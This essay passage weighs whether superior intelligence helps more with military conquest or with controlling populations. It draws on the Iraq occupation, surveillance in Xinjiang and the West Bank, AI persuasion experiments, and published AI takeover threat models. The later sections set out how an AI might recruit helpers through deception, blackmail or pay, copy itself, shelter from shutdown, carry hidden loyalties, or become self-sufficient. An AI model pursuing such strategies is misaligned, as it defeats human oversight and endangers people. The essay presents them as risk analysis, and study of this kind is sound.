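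Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared the dates when that company switched on its masts with the military records of attacks that Berman and colleagues used. In areas that gained new coverage, violence fell by about 40 per cent of its average level. Masts that only added capacity where phones already worked did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the company was just building where the war was dying down. Each mast cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which was very little by the standards of the war.

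Phones could have reduced violence in two ways. American forces could track and intercept insurgents' calls, which helped them find and kill Zarqawi, al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq, in 2006. Civilians could also report insurgents without being seen talking to a soldier, which made informing less risky. Shapiro and Weidmann think tips mattered because attacks decreased near the new masts, whereas interception would mostly have helped the Americans catch senior insurgents, whose arrest would reduce attacks over a wider area. This evidence is indirect because records of tips and intercepts are secret, but an American officer told Shapiro and Weidmann that local people passed on far more information after his unit helped to restore coverage west of Fallujah in 2007.

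The effect depends on who can use the information. An earlier study linked mobile coverage to slightly more armed conflict in Africa, where many governments could do little with a tip. In Afghanistan the Taliban forced companies to switch off their masts at night so that villagers could not call the army. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in India also attacked phone networks. Tips by phone depend on people choosing to call, so the Iraqi result supports making it safe to talk more than it supports watching people who stay silent.

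### Surveillance in China

China has the most experience of using AI to watch people who may not want to obey. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The study used 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to TerraDaily, a science news site. The incidents came from news reports, which miss protests that censors conceal. Most of the protesters were unarmed, and they already lived under a government with officials in every neighbourhood.

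Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, is closer to the problem an occupier faces. It has about 25 million people, roughly as many as Iraq had in 2003. Many are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and some Uyghurs had carried out deadly attacks. From 2016 the Chinese government built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the system's police app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it could flag people for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

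According to documents leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning detention camps, and criminally detained 706. China called the documents fabricated. If they are genuine, the government was willing to detain people on false alarms. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more.

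The government reported no more terrorist attacks after early 2017, so this was effective control as well as a human-rights disaster. But it took a huge number of people. Xinjiang advertised around 100,000 police and security jobs in about a year, and more than a million officials regularly stayed with local families. Much of the platform's data came from police officers typing answers into a phone. It is therefore hard to know how much the software added to a police state that was already growing quickly. China also claims the region as its own, and no neighbouring country shelters insurgents fighting there.

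AI may reduce the labour that surveillance requires. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing language models to monitor what people write in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. Earlier systems could store these messages, but the police needed someone who knew the language to read them.

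### Watching under occupation

Israel has used similar tools in the West Bank, which it has occupied since 1967. In 2023 Amnesty International described Red Wolf, a system that scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron and adds people it doesn't recognise to a database. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. People in the unit said its ambition was "a million calls an hour". Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month.

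These systems probably make it easier to find a suspect after an attack, but they have not replaced troops in the West Bank. Hundreds of soldiers still guard about 800 Israeli settlers in central Hebron, and the army has kept raiding the territory's cities.

Databases of names and fingerprints can also outlast an occupation, which gives residents who expect the occupier to leave a new reason not to collaborate. American forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from perhaps three million Iraqis and from many Afghans, including some who worked for the Americans. The Taliban captured some of the scanning devices when they took Afghanistan in 2021, though it is unclear how much data they could get from the devices.

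### Can a machine talk people round?

The best experiments on AI persuasion come from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

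The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. Debaters could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. Their group included four world champions, and it chose the topics and prepared in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
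| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won by giving people more information faster. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

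When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks to use for their own purposes. For some, it secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

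These results are more consistent than they seem. A chatbot is persuasive when someone argues with it, but most people don't choose to. That may be why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside experiments.

### Persuading people under foreign rule

Neither experiment tested people living under a foreign army. The participants faced no danger whatever they decided and had no reason to hate the persuader. One finding suggests that AI could help an occupier, since 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. But people whose relatives have died in an air raid are much harder to persuade than British opponents of a tax proposal.

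People would also know that an occupier's chatbot was meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent, and showing them its instructions, weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues tested. Merely labelling it as AI made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson about AI persuasion also gave some protection, and insurgents would be willing to provide such lessons.

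An occupier could hide its role, but it would then have to work indirectly, as in the eight-week experiment. It could also force people to take part, which a company can't do to its customers. China's camps made detainees sit through political instruction for months. Nobody outside the government knows how many detainees changed their minds, because they had good reason to pretend they had.

Opinion was also not the main obstacle in Iraq. Talking to each of Iraq's 25 million people for fourteen minutes would have taken about 6 million hours, or a year's work for 3,000 people. The coalition could have paid for that, so it was not held back by a shortage of persuaders. Even people it won over might have been too frightened to inform. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers as the British experiments, found that chatbots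 can change political behaviour as well as opinions, but the actions included signing petitions, which is very safe in Britain, unlike informing in Iraq.

Persuasion might matter more if it changed what people expect to happen. Peace Science Digest's *Political Violence in Post-9/11 Wars* summarises research which found that news reports hostile to the United States encouraged the insurgency in Iraq by convincing undecided civilians that the Americans were failing. A chatbot could try to convince them of the opposite. But people in an occupied town can see who controls the street at night, so the claim would have to be at least nearly true.

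Machine translation, a simpler use of language models, would probably have helped the coalition more. In 2006 the American embassy in Baghdad had about 1,000 staff, of whom 33 spoke Arabic, six of them fluently, according to the Iraq Study Group, a panel appointed by Congress. Good translation would have let every patrol understand what shopkeepers told it. It would also have helped officers bargain with tribal leaders, who could bring over thousands of fighters. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than an experienced diplomat at making such deals.

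### Soldiers who can refuse

Most rulers have never been able to enforce their orders alone. The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this fact in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power comes from other people, who give him authority, labour, skills and property. Even punishment depends on obedience, since a dictator needs policemen to make arrests and guards to run his prisons. If enough people stop obeying at the same time and keep refusing despite punishment, the ruler's power disappears.

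Sharp's examples include foreign occupations. In 1942 Norway's pro-German government ordered teachers to join a Nazi-led union. Most of the country's 12,000 teachers refused. The government arrested about 1,000 of them and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic. It gave up the plan after the rest held out.

The coalition in Iraq had the same problem with its own recruits. In April 2004 it ordered a battalion of about 620 soldiers from the new Iraqi army to support American marines in Fallujah. The soldiers refused to go, saying they had not joined to fight other Iraqis.

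Refusal is a weaker protection than Sharp's theory can make it sound. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Foreign soldiers are less likely to refuse, because they don't share a language or relatives with the people they police. An occupier who wants taxes, workers or a friendly government needs the inhabitants' cooperation, but the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that an occupier who wants only the land may not need it.

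### Could AI make refusal irrelevant?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. They mean AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. If machines could do those jobs, one person might control all of the machines, without the risk that people in those jobs would quit or join protests.

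Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could openly build military systems that obey him over the law. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testing fails to detect and that spreads as those systems help to build later ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power with help that nobody else could match. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they recommend building military AI to follow the law and preventing any one person from controlling too much of it.

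The argument is sound if machines can do the work. A Norwegian government with AI tutors would not have needed the teachers, though it would still have needed parents to let their children listen. But the machines would bring new weaknesses. Thousands of robots running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers rarely do, and an enemy who found one flaw could perhaps disable them all. The machines would also need engineers to control and repair them, and those engineers could refuse or sabotage the work.

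Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with coups, in which leaders turn on their own country. Replacing soldiers with machines is most dangerous there because a human general is more likely to disobey an order to fire on his own capital. An occupier's troops usually obey, but there are too few of them, voters at home want them back, and the local recruits who should replace them may refuse to fight. Machines could solve all of these problems if they could do police work.

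### What robots cannot do yet

Machines can't do most of this work. In September 2023, New York police began testing a wheeled robot called the K5 in the Times Square subway station. It had cameras and a button for calling help, but it couldn't climb stairs or arrest anyone, and human officers accompanied it. The police stopped using it after a few months.

Robots have advanced faster in war. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position using only flying drones and ground robots. The surviving Russians surrendered to the machines, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines. People operated the robots remotely and then had to take charge of the prisoners. In 2022 the Israeli army equipped a checkpoint in Hebron with a turret that can fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, which a person also controls remotely.

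A drone can follow a man home or kill him, but it can't search his kitchen, handcuff him or calm his neighbours. An occupier that can enforce its rules only by killing from the air will kill many innocent people, as the Americans did in Vietnam. Humanoid robots might eventually make arrests, but Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, says the battery in its widely sold G1 lasts about two hours, and a struggling suspect could easily knock the robot over.

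There are also far too few humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, mostly for research, entertainment and simple factory work. Quinlivan's ratio for Iraq called for almost 40 times that many soldiers and police. Factories can expand quickly, so the shortage is a smaller obstacle than the robots' lack of skill.

A robot that could walk a beat and speak Arabic might learn as much as the 101st Airborne's foot patrols did, without risking a soldier's life. Robots could also let the occupier stay for decades, so residents would have less reason to fear what happens to informants after it leaves. But Edelstein found that occupations also fail when people stop believing the occupier will ever go, and a promise to leave would be very hard to believe if the occupier's force never needed to go home.

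## Would superior intelligence help more with conquest than with control?

Superior intelligence would probably help with both tasks. Which one it helped more would depend on how strong the opposing army was and on whether the conqueror needed the population for anything. The argument that conquest would gain more goes like this:

1. An attacker can defeat an army without its consent, by destroying it or leaving it unable to fight.
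2. Better plans, faster decisions and better weapons all help an attacker do this, and superior intelligence would supply them.
3. A ruler controls a population only if most people obey and some collaborate.
4. Whether they do depends mainly on their interests, their fears and who they expect to rule them later, and even a very intelligent ruler can't change these much.
5. Superior intelligence would therefore help more with conquest than with control.

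The conclusion could mean either that a superintelligent conqueror would still find it easier to beat armies than to govern populations, or that superior intelligence would raise the chance of conquest more than the chance of control. Suppose a strong state has a 97 per cent chance of beating a weak army and a 25 per cent chance of controlling the country afterwards, and a superintelligent planner raises these to 99 and 45 per cent. Conquest is still far easier, but the chance of control has risen by 20 percentage points and the chance of conquest by only two. Against an army of equal strength, the same planner might raise the chance of victory from 50 to 80 per cent. In that case, intelligence would help more with conquest.

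### Weisiger on persuasion and war

Weisiger defends the claims about control. He doubts that AI would have changed the outcome in Iraq and Afghanistan by adding military capacity, because the United States did not fail there for lack of it. He also argues that no message, however well worded, can persuade politicians, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. AI might make governing harder, because people who suspected that a machine had written the conqueror's messages would probably resist more stubbornly.

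He is probably right about core interests, but an occupier can often get help without asking people to act against those interests. The sheikhs of Anbar changed sides to protect themselves, and an occupier that understood their interests better might have made a deal with them sooner. Nobody knows whether suspicion of AI would strengthen resistance. In the chatbot experiments, people who learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them changed their minds less, but that is a much milder reaction than taking up arms.

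Deception is a better reason to expect AI to help more with conquest than with control. A deceiver needs to change only what people believe, and in battle the false belief may have to last just a few days. In May 1940 the French and British sent their best troops into Belgium and realized too late that the main German attack was coming through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south. But an occupier who lies about when the electricity will come back has to keep governing people after they discover the lie.

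Weisiger uses the same campaign to show the limits of cleverness. If the Allies had recognised the attack sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German columns. An AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

He adds that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to cover only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will meet the reserves half the time, however clever it is. But a clever attacker could intercept the order or find a third route, and people are bad at being random. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professional poker players over 120,000 hands, although it lost many of them. A general who loses his army in the first battle may not be able to fight another.

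Weisiger also thinks speed would bring smaller gains than many people expect. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and netting, and any weapon that worked well became a target. An army of AI-controlled machines would lose them quickly and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Well-supplied defenders could use AI too, which would make their positions even more dangerous to attack. But he expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones like Iraq's.

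He is more cautious about hacking. He thinks AI might be far better at it than people, but could not reliably reach computers with no internet connection. That is true, but such computers can still be infected. Around 2009 the worm Stuxnet got into isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle, because an attacker that misses a few missiles could lose several cities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) analyse the opposite view, that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over states without it. They attribute this view to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and conclude that such dominance would require both a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match gradual gains, and a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Weisiger thinks hiding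 nuclear weapons will remain easier than finding them.

He therefore thinks AI would help less with conquest than enthusiasts expect, and hardly at all with control.

### What limits each task

The table compares what limits a conqueror in each task, and how much each limit would ease with better thinking or machine labour. The ratings are rough judgments based on Iraq and the other wars. The last column assumes robots that can do a patrolman's job, which today's robots can't.

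| Constraint | Defeating an army | Controlling a population | Better thinking | Machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Where enemy units are and whether they will fight | Who the resisters are and who might make a deal | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |
| Planning | Routes, timing and supplies | Who will govern, and with what forces | Helps a lot | Hardly helps |
| Equipment | Often decisive | Useful, seldom decisive | Helps slowly, through new designs | Helps a lot |
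| Numbers | Enough to beat an army | Enough to protect everyone | Helps a little | Helps a lot |
| Time | Usually weeks or months | Years or decades | Helps a little, by avoiding mistakes | Lets the occupier stay, but does not make it welcome |
| Local allies | Sometimes necessary | Nearly always necessary | Helps somewhat, through better bargains | Reduces the need for them |
| Political will | Support at home for a short war | Support at home for a long stay, and a population that accepts the ruler | Hardly helps | Helps at home only |

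Superior intelligence helps most with planning, which matters in both conquest and control. Control is harder mainly because it takes more people, time and local help, and a large supply of obedient labour would help more with these than genius would. Half a million robot policemen with the judgment of an average sergeant would probably have done more for Iraq in April 2003 than one brilliant planner.

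Thinking and labour would do little about residents who object to any foreign ruler, or about promises that nobody has reason to believe. An occupier with better judgment would at least know which promises not to make.

### The case that control would gain more

In 2003 the coalition had such superior equipment, and such a weak enemy, that its mistakes hardly mattered. A better planner could have saved some lives and shortened the invasion by a few days.

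Mistakes did much more damage during the occupation than during the invasion. The occupation's mistakes included ignoring the looters, abolishing the army and failing to make use of the Sunni tribes' early offers of help. A better choice was available in each case, and some would have required few extra soldiers. Differences in judgment between units also seem to have mattered, since the 101st Airborne Division learned far more from local people than the division next to it did.

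An AI might improve on human rulers by more than it improves on human generals. An arrest can calm a street or start a feud, depending on whom the soldiers take and what they tell his family, while a shell does the same damage whoever fires it. Armies also already have staff colleges, war games and computers to help them fight. An AI governor could speak every local dialect, remember every family quarrel and have time to hear every complaint, which no human governor has ever done.

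Two things weaken the argument. Historians study the mistakes of failed occupations more than those of winning armies, so the list of errors in Iraq may overstate how much good judgment mattered. Also, even the better methods used after 2007 did not produce a government that both Sunnis and Shia would obey.

The other weakness is that equipment also comes from thinking. American tanks and guided bombs took decades of engineering, so crediting the victory to equipment and not to intelligence is misleading. A superintelligence might design far better weapons, though this would take time. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out in 2023 that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

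Because victory was nearly certain anyway in a war like Iraq's, superior intelligence could add more to control than to conquest, though control might still be unlikely.

### An AI that gives the orders

American officials rejected good advice in 2003, so a smarter adviser might have changed nothing. AISafety.info, an educational website about AI risk, defines intelligence to include any trait that goes into making effective decisions. By that definition, Rumsfeld's dismissal of Shinseki's estimate was a failure of intelligence, and a superintelligent AI that made the decisions itself, rather than advising, would not have dismissed it.

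That definition makes the argument too easy, because any bad decision would then show a lack of intelligence. A more useful question is what an AI could have done in Rumsfeld's place. It could have told the troops to guard the ministries and paid Iraq's soldiers from the first week, but it could not have kept half a million troops in Iraq or made Maliki trust the Sunnis. Its best decision might have been to settle for another strongman or not to invade. A conqueror that avoided hopeless occupations would have a much better record, even if it were no better at running them.

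An AI in command would also rely on people to carry out its orders and report truthfully. Saddam's commanders were afraid to tell him the truth because he might have them shot, but an AI could promise not to kill people for honest reports.

An AI that is meant only to advise may also end up deciding. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which politicians still vote on laws but rely on AI to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. A war cabinet that relied on AI this heavily would struggle to overrule its advice, even if ministers still chose the aims of the war.

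### A much larger gap

Wars between people may reveal little about a much more intelligent conqueror, because human opponents are all about equally clever. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence facing humanity to people facing chimpanzees, whom we would defeat even if they united and matched us in number. A chess player can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat him without being able to predict how. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* applies this reasoning to Cortés, whose modest advantages in information and coordination were enough to defeat the Aztecs, and a superintelligence's advantages would be far larger.

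In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. He sees the gap in understanding and technology between them and us as a step from zero to one that can't happen again, because people already have symbolic language and build on what earlier generations learned. Modern humans existed for more than 200,000 years before they began to farm, so their brains alone did not give them power over the rest of nature. They also needed large populations, time and accumulated tools. But an AI would not have to wait for the tools, since it would start with nearly everything that people have written down.

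The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives two examples of a huge gap in intelligence failing to bring control. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, he points out that Einstein could not have reasoned an unwilling cat into a carrier. His other example is Australia's "Emu War" of the 1930s, when soldiers with machine guns attacked emus to help struggling farmers. The birds scattered, and most survived.

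The soldiers had failed against the emus because they used the wrong method. The authorities later succeeded by paying bounties for dead birds, which gave thousands of local people with guns a reason to shoot them. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

The claim that conquest is easier than control fits human dealings with animals quite well. People have driven many large species to extinction, often without meaning to. By the geographer Jared Diamond's count, though, they have domesticated only 14 of 148 species of large plant-eating mammals. But people, unlike zebras, can understand offers and threats, so an AI might find them much easier to control than we find zebras.

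AISafety.info acknowledges that greater intelligence matters only where there are many possible strategies. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues more broadly that many real problems have no hidden solution vastly more efficient than the ones people already use. Both war and governing clearly leave room for unexpected moves, and governing probably leaves more. A larger gap in intelligence would therefore make the evidence from Iraq a less reliable guide to both tasks, but it gives little reason to think that intelligence would help more with conquest than with control.

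### Recruiting people

An AI without an army could try to recruit one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggests how in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. The AI could deceive, blackmail or pay people, or sincerely promise to treat its helpers better once it was in charge. Cortés also recruited nearly all of his army locally. An AI would have almost 200 states to approach, some of them losing wars and glad of any help.

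Lee doubted this, arguing that people are most easily persuaded face to face by someone they trust, whereas an AI would start with no friends and couldn't meet anyone in person. Part of this objection is out of date, because chatbots have since been more persuasive than professional canvassers in text conversations. But changing a stranger's opinion about a tax is much easier than getting him to betray his country. Lee also expected organisations to notice when an outsider kept asking their staff odd questions, and to tell the staff to stop answering.

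Paying people would probably work better than persuading them. Many people already take orders and payment from employers they have never met, and most would not need to know what their work was for.

Keeping allies is harder than hiring them, because they have to believe the arrangement will last. An AI would have one advantage, since it would not retire, lose an election or go home. But Tlaxcala kept its privileges partly because Spain still needed local rulers to collect tribute. If an AI was going to need nobody in a few years, its helpers would have good reason to wonder what would happen to them then. Some would help anyway, because they were desperate or never realised whom they were working for.

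### Conquest without obedience

An AI that wanted only land, energy and minerals would not need people to obey it, though it might need them out of the way. When Karnofsky writes that AIs could defeat humanity, he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone. Only enslavement requires obedience. An AI that meant to kill everyone would not have to tell insurgents from civilians or persuade anyone to trust its promises, so the record of occupations has almost no bearing on whether it would succeed.

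Karnofsky's argument rests on numbers more than on genius. He assumes that the AIs are only about as capable as people, that training the first one takes 10^30 calculations, and that running it takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run AIs for a total of

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million AIs to work for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and multiply. With help from human allies, some could set up what he calls a headquarters, a property safe from shutdown where they could develop weapons.

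Karnofsky chose these figures to illustrate what might happen if such AI arrived around 2036, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a tenth of 300 million is still 30 million, more than all the active-duty soldiers in the world. He also thinks that keeping the number of AIs small might not help, because a single one that broke into enough servers could copy itself and earn money to rent more.

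Lee could not accept the step from computers to weapons. In a reply on Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most rich countries, it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the workers would realise they were making killer robots and report it. On an uninhabited island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport. Small secret workshops could make plenty of rifles, but not the heavy weapons needed for a world war. Lee expected governments to notice and stop any such attempt long before it threatened the world.

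This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI starts with nothing and has to arm itself in secret. It is much weaker if a government builds the factories openly and lets AI run them, or if the AI doesn't need heavy weapons. Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turned against them. His remedy was to keep it away from weapons and other vital infrastructure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree largely about how much control people will give AI. Karnofsky's argument is stronger on this point, because companies can make money and armies can gain speed by giving AI more control.

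Killing everyone instead of controlling them would leave the AI without people to maintain it. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied how AI might cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, they concluded that it would need human helpers or capable robots to act in the physical world, and a way to survive once its human maintainers were gone. One RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to cause than many people think. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI that can't replace people also depends on a power supply and a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or switch off.

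### When machines can maintain themselves

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Such AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build the robots that did all this. Cegłowski reckons that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make chips again.

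In early 2026 Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and might be within five. Lee put the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his middle estimate was 50 years. They explain in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, that they disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and repair costs matter as much. Six years earlier he had seen small delivery robots work well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't.

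Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies badly want more chips, so they have good reason to train AI on this knowledge. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job poorly at first and improve by trial and error.

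Until then, an AI that had taken over would still need human workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. A conquering AI would therefore have much the same problem as an occupier. If it needed 20 million workers and one in 1,000 was willing to risk sabotage, it would face 20,000 saboteurs, some of them in power stations and chip factories. That is as many as the insurgents in the earlier example of an occupied country. At the same rate, an AI that needed only 1,000 workers would face one saboteur.

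A small workforce would also be easier to pay well, watch closely or threaten. Cotra thinks that once the number of workers fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. But each worker would be harder to replace, so a single strike could do more damage. Lee thinks the number will stay far above that for a long time, because the work is spread across the world. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that machines can't.

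Lee can imagine a society where AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but he hopes nobody would put up with it. The German occupation of France suggests that many would if the AI controlled their wages and rations. The AI might not need much force if the work paid well and most people did not see what it was for.

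Cotra warns against treating self-sufficiency as the point where the danger begins, because an AI could take over and keep firm control while it still needed people for physical work. It would need to be self-sufficient only before killing everyone, since otherwise it would destroy itself too.

After that point, the difficulty of controlling people would no longer protect them, because the AI would have to win only once and would not need anyone's obedience afterward. If it let people live, it would still have to guard its mines and power lines against them, much as the coalition had to guard Iraq's pipelines. But it could do this with its own machines, and no voters would press it to withdraw them.

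### A human ruler with AI

Most human rulers want their subjects alive because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that governments funded by oil depend less on their taxpayers and can ignore them more easily. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its policing, the government could ignore nearly everyone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots that follow every order, then uses them to suppress uprisings. Such a ruler would have no foreign army to defeat at home, so the machines would help him almost entirely with control, and their obedience would matter more than their intelligence. He could still be overthrown. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had oil revenue but lost power in 2011, when part of his army defected and foreign aircraft bombed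 the rest. A robot army would not have defected, but foreign aircraft would still have attacked it.

Ruling another country would be harder, since many people there would object to him as a foreigner however well his machines worked. But he might have more time than the Americans had in Iraq. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to dominate other states would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power over their own country. A government that no longer had to answer to its voters could continue an occupation long after they had tired of it.

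Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove people who might refuse a disastrous order. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in command of their weapons. This would preserve some chance of refusal on both sides, but it would be hard to check whether the officer in command was really making the decisions.

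Unlike an AI that acts for itself, a human ruler can ignore good advice. He can also choose an AI that agrees with him, which would leave him no better informed than Saddam was. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to expect a quick and fairly easy victory, frequently because of a new technology. AI could encourage that expectation even when only the fighting would be quick and easy. A government might then invade with a superb plan for reaching the capital but, like the United States in 2003, far too few people to run the country afterwards.
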